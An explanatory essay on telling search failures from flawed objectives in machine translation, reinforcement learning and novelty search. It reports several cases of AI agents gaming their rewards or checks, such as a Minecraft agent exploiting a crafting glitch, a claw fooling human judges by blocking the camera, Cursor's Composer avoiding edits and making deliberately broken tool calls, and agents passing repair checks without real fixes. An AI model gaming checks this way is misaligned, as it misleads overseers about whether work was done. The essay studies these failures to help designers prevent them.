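Ng's two cases correspond to search errors and model errors in machine translation. A translation model assigns a probability to every possible output sentence, and beam search looks for the most probable one. In 2019 nobody had measured how often beam search failed to find it, because there are more possible 20-word sentences than atoms in the observable universe.

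Stahlberg and Byrne developed a search method guaranteed to find a model's most probable translation. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so adding a word cannot raise it. Their program first runs beam search to get a complete translation. It then builds other translations word by word, and abandons any partial one whose probability falls below that of the best complete translation so far, since no continuation could beat it. They ran this on all 2,169 sentences of a standard English–German test set and measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a human one (higher is better).

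| Search method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (always takes the likeliest next word) | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search with 10 candidates | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens (words or pieces of words).

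Ordinary beam search had hidden the fault by dropping the empty translation at the first step. An empty translation consists of a single end marker, and a model rarely gives that marker much probability as the first word. In German–English models that Shi, Xiao and Knight later studied, it got about 1 chance in 12,000, too little to rank among the ten best first steps. A full-length translation starts with a more probable word, but its total probability shrinks with each word added, and by the end it has often fallen below that of the empty translation.

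Increasing the number of candidates from ten to 100 reduced search errors slightly, to 53.6%, but made the translations worse because they became too short. The middle row of the table, where the search fails more than half the time, therefore does not by itself show that a better search would help. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that such systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors", which they found highly unsatisfactory.

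Ng's test could have missed this too. It compares the human translation with whatever beam search returned, and beam search never returned an empty sentence. The climber that stops at position 3 on landscape B poses the same problem, because the overrated candidate lies beyond the point where the search stopped. Running the search at two strengths and using the weaker run's output as the known good solution can catch the error without a human translation. If the stronger search returns a translation that scores higher but is worse, the objective has ranked the pair wrongly.

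With the output length fixed, the model's score was a decent guide to translation quality. On the roughly half of the test set where it was feasible, exact search restricted to the length of the human translation scored 37.9 BLEU, against 37.0 for beam search. Dividing each model score by the sentence's length, a popular remedy, eliminated the very short outputs but left exact search at 36.4 BLEU, still behind beam search.

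### What later work found

Those results describe translation models of 2019, and later researchers disagreed about what was wrong. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) traced the problem to two features of training. One is label smoothing, a common technique that stops a model from becoming too sure of the correct word. It slightly lowers the probability at every word, so the reductions add up in longer translations. The paper gives an example using log probabilities, where the score closer to zero is better. Without smoothing, a 20-word translation scores about −8.0 and the empty one −8.94, so the full translation ranks higher. With smoothing, the scores are −10.2 and −9.41, so the empty one ranks higher.

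The other feature is that sentences of every length end with the same marker. The model learns that the marker is common and assigns some probability to it in the first position, where it never appeared in training. When Shi and colleagues gave each sentence length its own end marker, the share of empty translations in German–English, with 512 candidates, fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. They also mention an older name for the lucky failures of a weak search, "fortuitous" search errors.

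In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) found that translation models reproduce many statistics of real translations well. They instead blame the rule of picking the single most probable translation. So many translations are possible that even the most probable one has a tiny share of the total probability, and they consider it essentially arbitrary.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argued that even a perfectly trained model's most probable output can be terrible. Suppose a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, each with a probability of about 1 in 10^30. If one training example in a trillion is junk, drawn from only ten bad texts, each of those texts is far more probable than any good abstract. Sampling from the model would almost never produce junk, but an exact search for the most probable output would always return it.

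The fault persisted in larger models. Yoshida and colleagues found that the best output was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts to LLaMA-7B, a general language model with 7 billion parameters. The figures were 16% and 7.7% for two versions trained further to follow instructions. When the researchers searched a translation model for the best output of a given length, up to 12 tokens, the results were nearly always fluent and relevant.

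They argue that "model error" covers two different problems, because a model can describe a language correctly while "find its most probable sentence" remains a misspecified objective. In that case the objective needs to change, for example by searching only among sentences of a set length, and more accurate training won't remove the problem.

### The Minecraft agent that crafted nothing

In translation, a weak search hid a wrong objective. In a Minecraft project, the two failures were harder to separate because an error in the reward created the dead end where the search got stuck.

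*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes OpenAI's attempt to train an agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new game. The agent had to chop wood, build a crafting table, and then make and mine with progressively better tools. It first learned to imitate players from about 70,000 hours of online video, and then practised by reinforcement learning. It got a reward for each item it made or collected along the way, such as 1 point for a crafting table, 4 for an iron pickaxe and 8 for a diamond pickaxe.

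Dharna and colleagues report a glitch in this reward. If a player clicks an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without being crafted. The item requires no materials and is useless, but the reward code still counted it. The agent learned to collect the point for a crafting table this way, and without a real table it couldn't make a wooden pickaxe or anything that depends on one.

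Whether the search or the objective was at fault depends on what one compares. A second agent, trained on extra video of the opening minutes of games before it practised, did not get stuck on the glitch and reached an average reward of 25, against about 13 for the first agent. The better behaviour scored higher over whole games, so at that scale the search was at fault. On a single step, a phantom table earns the same 1 point as a real one for less effort, so there the objective was at fault. The misspecified reward for that step created a local optimum, much as the faulty grasping reward may have done for the arm that flipped its brick.

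The same reward also contained an ordinary deceptive step. The fastest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down as soon as the wooden pickaxe is ready, but this leaves behind the crafting table that the agent needs to make a stone pickaxe. The reward is correct here, since the cobblestone is real and the agent does need it. Correcting the reward code would remove the phantom table but not this problem.

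It is unclear how much damage the glitch did. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers considered it the main reason the first agent never made a pickaxe. The original paper doesn't mention the glitch, and reports that the same kind of agent mined iron ore and made furnaces before failing to smelt iron. The agent's reward of about 13 fits the paper's account better, because the published reward list gives 12 points in total for the wooden and stone items and the iron ore, and only 4 for everything up to the crafting table. The anecdote may describe other runs.

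### Ties

The phantom table and the real one tied for only a single step. Sometimes the intended solution and a useless one tie for the top score on the whole task, as with SpecBench's visible tests, which a lookup table could nearly pass. The score then doesn't distinguish the two solutions, so the one the search finds depends on its biases.

In a third corridor, for example, positions 0 to 5 score 5, 4, 3, 3, 4 and 5. Each position's score equals its worth, except that position 5 is worth nothing. A climber that starts at position 2 goes left and ends at position 0, the intended solution. One that starts at position 3 goes right and ends at position 5, which has the same score but is worth nothing. More search won't help the second climber, because no position has a higher score.

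The first climber's success is a problem because it gives no sign that the objective is flawed. *StoreBench* (2026), a simulated online shop in which AI agents act as the merchant, had a fault of this kind. One part of the score measured continuity of service, but divided by the number of time windows the agent had played. An agent that quit after 5 of the 60 windows scored 1.0, the same as one that worked to the end, whereas dividing by all 60 windows would have given it 0.08. Before the designers fixed this, 97% of trials scored 1.0 on this part, and the agent had quit early in only 16 of those. If the designers had looked only at the scores, or at a handful of typical runs, they would probably not have noticed the fault.

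Changing the search method can reveal a tie. The dungeon game NetHack includes a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. A benchmark task asks an agent to reach her, and its reward code checks whether her symbol is next to the agent. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that succeeded 40% of the time without leaving the first level, on a task where earlier methods had often failed. It hunted and ate a monster called the yellow mold, which made it hallucinate. Hallucination randomly changes how nearby monsters look, and eventually one looked like the Oracle. A genuine visit would have earned the same reward, so under Ng's rule for ties, the objective is at fault. Earlier methods had not found this trick. The researchers suspected that their agent, which used a language model's assessments of progress, explored deeply enough to encounter rarer parts of the game.

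Ng's rule doesn't explain why the two solutions tied, and the reason can be innocent. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote all seven tests a task asked for but put them in a new file, though the task's rubric required an existing one. The checker passed it. The paper counts the pass as unearned but doesn't call it reward hacking, because nothing ties the agent's choice to a weakness in the checker. In another case, an agent had seen the opening characters of a code it was supposed to compute, and made up an ingredient that happened to produce a match. Both passes show that the checker is too weak, and the repair is the same whatever the agent was doing.

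### What the test needs

The comparison test requires a known good solution, which the most ambitious searches lack. Human pilots and translators can provide good landings and translations for comparison, but Karl Sims had no high-scoring runner to compare with his falling creatures.

A different search can sometimes find the missing solution. In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, novelty search produced robots that reached the goal. Those robots scored better on distance than the ones stuck behind walls, so the objective-driven search was at fault. Ng's slides apply the same idea to two spam filters. Suppose one type of filter does better than the type an engineer wants to use, on the accuracy measure that matters. The engineer can put the better filter's settings into the formula that the worse one was trained to maximise. If they score higher than the worse filter's own settings, training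 stopped short of the formula's maximum. If they don't, the formula is the wrong one to maximise.

The borrowed solution should also be one that the search could have produced. A human pilot may use information or fine movements that the program's controller can't represent. The pilot's flight would earn a higher reward, and the test would attribute the failure to the search, although no search over those controllers could have matched the pilot's flight.

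Someone also has to judge which solution is better, and judges make mistakes in both directions. Dharna and colleagues describe a robot claw trained on the choices of people who watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked closer to grasping an object. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold it. Judges who believe the grasp succeeded see no failure to diagnose, so they never run the test. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to see.

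AlphaGo's famous 37th move shows how the opposite mistake could happen. Some Go players were so shocked that they thought the program's operator had misplaced the stone. If one of them had run the comparison with a conventional move as the known good solution, AlphaGo would presumably have rated its own move higher, and the player would have concluded that its scoring was wrong. AlphaGo's win showed otherwise, but many tasks have no final result that could correct such a judgment.

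When there are too many results for people to inspect, researchers now use a model to judge them. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing faults in computer systems, has a language model rate each attempt for suspicion from 0 to 1. A rating of 0.85 or more marks attempts that typically aim to pass the checks without the intended repair, for example by restoring service temporarily when the task calls for a lasting fix. The paper also compares other model judges and includes human review of some of the tasks. The rating is itself a written score that stands in for what people want, so it can be wrong in the same ways as the objective it checks.

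## Can repairing one failure cause the other?

Designers usually respond to a search error by adding something to guide the search, and to a flawed objective by adding a requirement or a penalty. Both repairs often add terms to the same score, so a term that fixes one problem can cause the other.

*Beyond black-box optimization* (Doncieux and Mouret, 2014) sorts the methods that evolutionary roboticists use to influence selection into two classes. *Goal refiners* aim to change the optimum by adding requirements, while *process helpers* aim to make the search more efficient without changing the optimum. In a talk the same year, *From Evolutionary Robotics to Developmental Robotics*, Doncieux (2014) explained that a fitness function both defines the goal and guides the search. A misspecified objective defines the wrong goal, while a deceptive one guides the search badly.

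One of Doncieux's goal refiners discourages controllers that work only in simulation by adding a second objective, an estimate of how well a behaviour will transfer to the real robot. Fitness sharing, which makes similar candidates split their score, is a process helper.

Doncieux and Mouret classify methods by what their designers intended, which can differ from what the methods do. In a footnote, they concede that some process helpers change the optimum by accident. They still count these as helpers as long as the change isn't straightforward and nobody has clearly identified it. Such a helper may reduce the search error while adding a specification error that nobody has noticed.

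### The bicycle that rode in circles

Many accidents of this kind come from *reward shaping*, which gives an agent rewards on the way to a goal instead of only at the end. The idea comes from animal training. Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) describe teaching a dog to fetch slippers. A trainer who waits for the complete trick may never have a chance to reward the dog, so the trainer first rewards it for entering the closet, then for going near the slippers, and then for picking them up.

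In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to balance and then ride to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

If the goal is 100 metres away and the agent earns 1 point for every metre gained and loses nothing for a metre lost, riding straight there earns 100 points. A loop that goes 10 metres towards the goal and 10 metres back earns 10 points and leaves the bicycle where it began, so eleven loops earn 110. A circle with a radius of 20 metres earns 40 points per lap, provided the goal lies outside it. Adding a large bonus for arrival wouldn't remove the problem, because the best plan would be to circle until time had almost run out and then ride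 to the goal.

The reward for arriving was a correct objective but gave little guidance. The shaping reward gave plenty of guidance, but its optimum was to keep circling, so more training would only have made the agent better at circling.

In *Reward Density and Process-Reward Hacking in a Code-Repair MDP*, a Stanford course report, Wheeler and Lofwall describe something similar in software. They trained a small network to direct a language model that repairs code, choosing at each step whether to run the tests, stop, or do something else. With a hand-designed reward for intermediate steps, the network solved none of the held-out problems in any of five training runs. It ran the tests more often than a version trained on a "cost-aware" reward (31% of its actions against 8%), chose to stop less often (4% against 19%), and took more steps per episode (an average of 14.5 against 5.2).

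### Two accounts of the boat race

The boat that circled a lagoon in CoastRunners looks like the same failure, but the two best-known accounts describe its reward differently. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that the reward was the game's own score, which gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

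Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a shaping reward that "changed the optimal policy" to going in circles. On this reading, someone wanted the boat to finish and added the points to help it learn. On OpenAI's account, the points were the entire objective, so the objective was misspecified from the start.

OpenAI's account is first-hand and should be trusted on what happened. The other reading still helps explain why the reward failed, because the targets resemble the metres gained by the bicycle. A player who wants to finish will hit the targets along the route, but they reappear, so a circling boat earns the reward again. If each target had given a reward only once, circling the lagoon would soon have stopped earning anything.

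Clark and Amodei mostly propose ways to supply a better goal. They suggest learning from human players, who would nearly all try to finish the race, or asking people to rate some of the agent's attempts. They also suggest inferring a sensible reward from many similar games, but warn that the agent could carry over the wrong lesson, such as treating driving off the road as a minor fault in a game where it is a serious one.

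### Paying for the change in a potential

The simplest repair for the bicycle is to charge as much for a metre lost as the agent earns for a metre gained. A loop of 10 metres out and 10 back then earns 10 − 10 = 0. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and pays the agent for the change in potential at each step:

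bonus for moving from s to s′ = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. For the bicycle, the potential could be the negative of the distance to the goal.

If γ is 1, so that later rewards count in full, the bonuses over a run from s₀ to sₙ add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

When the bonuses along a path are summed, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last potentials remain. The total bonus around a closed loop is therefore zero. If all runs start in the same state and end at the same goal, every policy gets the same total bonus, so the best policy stays the best.

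Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the paper, illustrates this with four positions in a row before a goal. Each step costs 1, and the final step into the goal earns 100. One attempt at shaping adds 3 points for every step to the right. The other gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and the goal 9, so that a step to the right adds 3 and a step to the left subtracts 3. The totals below are for a bicycle that starts at the first position:

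| Route | No shaping | 3 points for each step right | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One step back on the way | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten steps back on the way | 77 | 116 | 86 |

If each step to the right earns 3 points, going back and forth raises the total, so the bicycle does best by never arriving. Potential-based shaping adds exactly 9 to every total.

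The factor γ keeps this true when later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the bicycle moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 3 and back. A reward equal to the plain difference in potential would give 3 now and −3 one step later. The −3 is worth only −2.7 now, so the loop would gain 0.3. The formula gives 2.7 for the first move and −3 for the second, which is also worth −2.7 now, so the two rewards cancel.

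The potential-based version of a reward shifts every policy's total by the same amount, so the policies keep the same order and a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every pair of rewards is hackable, but pairs that rank every policy identically are exceptions, and the original reward and its potential-based version are such a pair.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive constant, may make a bad policy optimal in some environment. A different bonus might still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer would have to show that it is.

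The cancellation also depends on how a run ends. If a time limit can end the run anywhere, a bicycle that stops 10 metres closer to the goal keeps 10 points without arriving. *EvIL* (2024) avoids this by adding a final reward for the change from the last state back to the first, which makes every run a closed loop.

### Why the right optimum can still be hard to find

Ng and colleagues' theorem holds for any potential function, even a badly chosen one. If a designer gave the highest potential to the states furthest from the goal, the best policy would stay the same, but learning it could take far longer. *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) notes that shaped agents converge to the same optimal policy as unshaped ones but behave differently while they learn.

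Many reinforcement learners estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring and correct the estimates with experience. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same corrections as an unshaped learner whose estimates start out with the potential already added. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, which can mislead the search even though the optimum stays correct. Suppose the designer of a maze robot uses minus the straight-line distance to the exit as the potential. A dead end 2 metres from the exit then starts at −2, and a corridor on the real route, 15 metres away, starts at −15. The robot is likely to try the dead end first and keep trying it until experience has lowered the estimate.

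Potential-based shaping doesn't help a search that sees only the total of a whole run, as the evolutionary searches in the maze experiments do. Once every run forms a closed loop, shaping adds zero to every total, so the search ranks its candidates exactly as before. The guarantee that shaping won't change the ranking also means that the bonus can't help such a search.

The ideal potential for a state is the best total reward the agent can still earn from there, which is close to what an earlier section called promise. Klassen notes that this choice would make learning easy. But a designer who knew those values would already have solved the problem, so in practice the potential is an estimate. Ng and colleagues tested one on a grid where the agent lost 1 point per step and each attempted move worked 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They estimated a square's value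 as minus its distance from the goal in steps, divided by 0.8, which gives −12.5 for a square 10 steps away. In a second grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. They report that such potentials can greatly shorten learning.

Adding a potential does not repair the original reward. If the objective is the boat's points, circling in the lagoon will remain the best policy, and a good potential may help the agent find the lagoon sooner.

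### The robot that stood still

Repairing a misspecified objective can also make it deceptive. A penalty added to block an exploit may discourage the clumsy early attempts that lead to the intended behaviour.

Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a real robot, the small four-legged Solo12, to follow speed commands. An agent rewarded only for matching the commanded speed did so very well but ignored everything else they cared about. They therefore added penalties for slipping feet, a tilting body, jerky movement and wasted power, among others. When all the penalties applied from the start, they observed that the agent could learn to ignore the speed command and stand still, which avoids most of the penalties.

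Their reward for speed makes this easy to understand. It falls off smoothly with the error, so a robot that stands still when told to walk at 1 metre per second still gets e⁻¹, or 37%, of the maximum. The other figures in this table are invented:

| Behaviour | Reward for speed | Penalties | Total without penalties | Total with penalties | Total with penalties tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
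| Stumbles forward | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.90 |
| Walks well | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Thrashes along at the right speed | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 | −3.50 |

Suppose the search can move only between neighbouring rows. Without penalties, thrashing scores highest, so the objective is misspecified. The penalties fix this by giving walking well the highest total, but they also create a dip in the score between standing still and walking. A search that starts with the robot at rest stays there, because moving toward walking first lowers the score. If the penalties are tripled, standing still scores highest and the objective is misspecified again.

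Aractingi and colleagues solved the problem by multiplying the penalties by a factor that rose slowly from 0 to 1. In the table, the robot first moves from standing to thrashing, then back one row to walking well as the penalties grow. By the end of training, the reward function is the same as if the full penalties had applied from the start.

They compared the two schedules, averaging three training runs for each. Agents that faced the full penalties from the start learned more slowly, varied more from run to run and finished with a lower total reward. These agents incurred low penalties but followed the speed command poorly. Agents on the gradual schedule did better on the same final reward, so by the comparison test the failure was in the search. The small penalty for leaving an invisible path also caused a search failure, because it stopped Malegaonkar and colleagues' agents from exploring.

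A gradual schedule can't help once a penalty is so heavy that the optimum itself is undesirable. When Aractingi and colleagues raised the weight on wasted power from 0 to 4, power consumption in a fast test fell from 17.7 to 10.2 watts, but the average speed error rose from 0.079 to 0.145 metres per second. They considered weights of 3 to 4 an attractive compromise and report that training failed above 10.

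### Penalties on top of penalties

Robotics researchers now often build these corrections in from the start. The walking reward in *Shape Your Body* (2026) has 23 terms, 19 of them penalties. If the main sum is negative, the agent gets zero for it instead, so a clumsy walker can't do worse on that part than one that does nothing. *Physical Imitation Learning* (2026) penalises excessive joint torque, among other things. It also penalises a low body, because otherwise the robot could save energy by crawling.

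*Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes a robot that had to reach a target by the end of each episode. It received its main reward at the end but received penalties throughout, which were higher while it walked, so it learned to wait until the last moment and then run. To get the robot started, the training program also gave it a temporary reward for moving in the right direction. This is close to the reward that sent the bicycle round in circles, but the program removed it after a few iterations, so it couldn't affect which behaviour scored best in the end. Removing a bonus is a simpler safeguard than designing a potential, though an agent that has already settled into a bad habit may keep it.

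The same pattern appears in coding assistants. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. Part of the reward depends on the model's edits, and bad edits lower it. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the drop in edits through its monitoring and changed the reward.

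This resembles the robot that stood still, but the cause may be different. Jackson and colleagues blame a quirk in the reward under which the incentive to ask "never reverses". That suggests asking scored better even for a model capable of good edits, in which case the penalty replaced one misspecified objective with another. They don't report the scores that would confirm or rule this out. A second case from the same system is clearer. Cursor had discarded training examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, and Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Counting those calls as failures fixed the problem.

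### Where novelty search fits

Doncieux lists rewarding diverse behaviour as a process helper, citing Lehman and Stanley's 2008 paper as one source. He also calls it task-agnostic, meaning it uses no knowledge of how to solve the task. In his group's version, diversity is a second objective alongside the original score. In pure novelty search, novelty alone guides the search, and what counts as a good result is left open until the final choice.

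Using novelty to guide the search and reward to make the final choice protects the optimum, whereas adding novelty to reward can change it. Suppose one candidate has a reward of 10 and a novelty of 0, and another has a reward of 6 and a novelty of 5. The second has the higher sum, 11 to 10. Ng and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this bonus, because a behaviour's novelty depends on what the search has already found and so isn't a fixed potential. Conti and colleagues also mixed novelty with reward, but they avoided the problem by making the final choice on reward alone.

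## Can the measure of novelty be gamed?

Even when the final choice is based on reward, as in Conti and colleagues' experiments, someone has to define what counts as novel during the search. Lehman and Stanley say that a novelty measure, like a fitness function, "must be fitted to the domain". The designer wants candidates that are interestingly different from earlier ones, but the program only calculates distances between lists of numbers. A novelty score is therefore also a specification, and a candidate can game it by scoring as new without differing in any way that matters.

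The damage from a poor novelty measure depends on why the designer wants novelty. If the aim is to reach a goal, as in the maze experiments, the search produces useless variety and search error remains. If the aim is variety itself, as when writing a set of exam questions, novelty is part of the objective, so a flaw in the measure causes specification error.

### The maze without outer walls

Lehman and Stanley tested whether novelty search depends on a closed space by removing two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could drive into the empty area around it. Novelty search had solved the closed maze almost every time, but solved the open one in only 5 of 100 runs. Selecting by distance to the goal solved the open maze in 2 of 100 runs, which is not significantly different.

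In the closed maze, a robot can only stop somewhere new by getting past walls, so selecting for new stopping places also selects for good steering. Outside the maze, a robot can stop somewhere new just by taking a slightly different heading. Suppose novelty is the squared distance to the nearest earlier robot, and two robots leave the maze and stop 300 units away on headings 5 degrees apart. They end up about 26 units from each other, so the second robot scores about 685. A robot that learns to turn a corner inside the maze and gets 10 units beyond any earlier robot scores only 100.

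The wandering robots satisfied the novelty score as written, without any simulator bug. A designer could fix the problem by restoring the walls or by giving no credit for positions outside them. Neither fix involves going back to the distance score, which failed in both versions of the maze.

### Choosing what counts as different

Lehman and Stanley also changed the behaviour description in the closed hard maze:

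| What the description records | Result |
|---|---|
| Final position | Solved in 39 of 40 runs |
| 200 positions along the route (400 numbers) | No significant loss of performance |
| Final position on a grid of 4 by 4 squares | Solved, but about three times more slowly |
| Final distance from the goal | Solved in 11 of 40 runs |

The third row comes from a series of 24 grids, ranging from 2 squares on each side to millions. Only 4 of the 960 runs needed more than 500,000 evaluations. The worst grid was 4 by 4 and could distinguish only 16 behaviours.

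Recording only the distance from the goal did much more harm, although it still beat selecting for a short distance. A dead end and a place on the real route get the same description if both are 20 units from the goal, so once the search has found the dead end, the place on the route no longer counts as new. Lehman and Stanley conclude that treating different behaviours as the same is harmful when it hides stepping stones.

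Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, made this more precise. They consider how likely a candidate's descendants are to reach each level of fitness after a given number of mutations, which is close to what an earlier section called promise. They argue that a description should group candidates for which these probabilities are similar and separate candidates for which they differ.

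They tested this on an artificial problem. Each candidate is four points on a 100 by 100 grid, all starting at (0, 0). The task is to move the first point to (99, 99), and the other three points don't matter.

| What the description records | Result |
|---|---|
| All four points | 41 of 70 runs solved |
| Three points | 49 of 70 runs solved |
| The first point only | 63,440 evaluations on average |
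| The first point, with the grid folded along the diagonal from start to goal | 27,427 evaluations on average |
| The first point, with the grid folded along the other diagonal | 6 of 70 runs solved |

Both folds halve the number of behaviours. The first treats (10, 40) and (40, 10) as the same place, which loses nothing because both are equally far from the goal and equally likely to lead to it. The second treats the start and the goal as the same place, so a candidate that gets close to the goal looks like one the search recorded at the beginning.

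The same problem appears when the grid is too coarse. When one mutation could move a point by up to 3 squares, grouping the positions into blocks 2 squares wide did no harm, but blocks 5 squares wide hurt the search. Novelty gives no direction inside a block, so the search must drift at random until it crosses into the next one.

The effect of long behaviour descriptions is harder to judge. Lehman and Stanley suggested that a description of 400 numbers did no harm because NEAT starts with small networks, which produce simple behaviours first. Kistemaker and Whiteson explain this differently. In the hard maze, a robot's earlier positions correlate strongly with its final one, so recording them adds little real variety. In the medium maze the correlation was weaker, and recording only the final position worked better than recording eight positions. But in a third maze, with many narrow corridors,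 eight positions worked better, contrary to their prediction. They speculate that in this maze a robot's route also affects what its descendants can achieve.

Choosing a description takes less knowledge than writing a good objective, because the designer needs to know which features affect success, but not how they affect it. Even so, Kistemaker and Whiteson warn that finding a good description may in general be as hard as solving the original problem. They find it ironic that a method meant to work independently of fitness needs prior knowledge related to fitness. The maze results are more encouraging, since several rough descriptions worked, but the designer still had to know that position mattered.

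### A screen of random images

Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning is closely related to novelty search. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), each agent had a model that predicted what it would see next, and the agent got more reward when the prediction was worse. With no other reward, agents got through more than 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. and learned to keep the ball in play in Pong. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in games because designers lay them out to keep showing players something new. In some Atari games that weren't designed this way, a curious agent scored worse than one acting at random.

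They then tested the "noisy-TV problem", a known thought experiment. In a maze of nine rooms, an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while one with an added curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although in some long runs the agent still ended up reaching the goal consistently. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes the result more starkly, saying that the agent learns to switch channels forever instead of moving.

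One version of the reward is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to what happened. Suppose the television shows one of 30 images, all equally likely. Even a perfect model gives each a probability of 1/30, so every press of the button earns a reward of about 3.4. A corridor that the model predicts with 99% confidence earns about 0.01. The reward for exploring the maze shrinks as the model improves, but the reward for watching the television stays near 3.4. More training on curiosity alone would therefore not move the agent away from the screen, so the fault is in the objective rather than the search.

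A score closer to the one novelty search uses has the same weakness. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent for the game Pokémon Red that earned a reward whenever the screen had no close match among those it had stored. It quickly left the starting room, then stayed in a part of the first town where animated water, flowers and walking people kept combining into screens that counted as new. The developer fixed this by requiring a bigger difference before a screen counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the map. Dharna and colleagues note that describing the screen at a higher level, such as by recording only that flowers are present, would have prevented this exploit but might allow others.

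Later methods avoid the random screen by changing the definition of new. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) trains the agent's internal representations of successive images to be as similar as possible. The paper argues that random images should then all end up near the same average, which is easy to predict and so gives little reward. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) estimates how much of a prediction error comes from randomness that learning cannot remove, and discounts that part. In its experiments, a television greatly reduced the number of places an ordinary curious agent visited but had almost no effect on the new agent. These methods solve the random screen problem in their test environments, but each covers only the kind of worthless surprise it was designed for.

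### Puzzles with false labels

In the mazes and video games, novelty was a means of reaching a goal, but sometimes variety is part of the product. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes ACES, a system built to produce programming puzzles that are both hard and varied. One language model writes a puzzle, another tries 50 times to solve it, and a labelling step lists the skills the puzzle requires, such as recursion or geometry. The archive has a cell for each combination of skills, about 21,700 in all, and the system measures variety by counting the filled cells.

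At each step, ACES picks a cell at random and prompts the first model for a puzzle that needs that cell's skills. In early experiments the model often wrote a simple, generic puzzle and listed the requested skills in its description, whether or not the puzzle needed them. The labelling step relied on the description and filed the puzzle under a rare combination of skills. The system uses puzzles from the filled cells nearest its target as examples for the next request, so a mislabelled puzzle with few neighbours was used as an example repeatedly, and the false descriptions spread. Dharna and colleagues, who retell the case, report that most of the cells filled this way in a run that started with only three puzzles.

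To game the measure of novelty, the loop only had to keep and copy the puzzles whose descriptions misled the labeller. It didn't need a model that had learned to cheat, and the system wasn't training the model that wrote the puzzles.

The remedy was to keep the writer's claims away from the labeller. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers hid the code comments. Pourcel and colleagues describe a separate step that writes the description without reference to the requested skills. They say this mitigates the problem, but warn that any feedback from an AI model is open to the same kind of hacking.

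They then checked the labeller against 60 puzzles they had labelled by hand. Of the skills it listed, 71% were correct, and it found 75% of those it should have listed. They also measured variety as the average distance between puzzles in numerical representations from models that ACES had not used during its search. ACES still produced more varied puzzles than the methods they compared it with.

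That second check does for variety what SpecBench's held-out tests do for code. One competing method shows why it is needed. It had searched for variety in one of those representations and did fairly well there, but its advantage largely disappeared under the other measures, so its puzzles were varied mainly by the measure it had optimised.

### Adding a basic test

A designer can stop a search from collecting useless novelty by requiring each candidate to pass a basic test. Lehman and Stanley proposed this in 2010 as *minimal criteria novelty search*. Kistemaker and Whiteson explain that the method sets the novelty of failing candidates to zero, and that it can speed up the search by shrinking the space of behaviours. In the maze without outer walls, for example, a designer could require robots to finish inside the maze.

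The idea comes from Lehman and Stanley's suggestion, in their 2011 paper, that natural evolution works partly like a search for novelty in which every lineage has to meet one requirement, reproduction.

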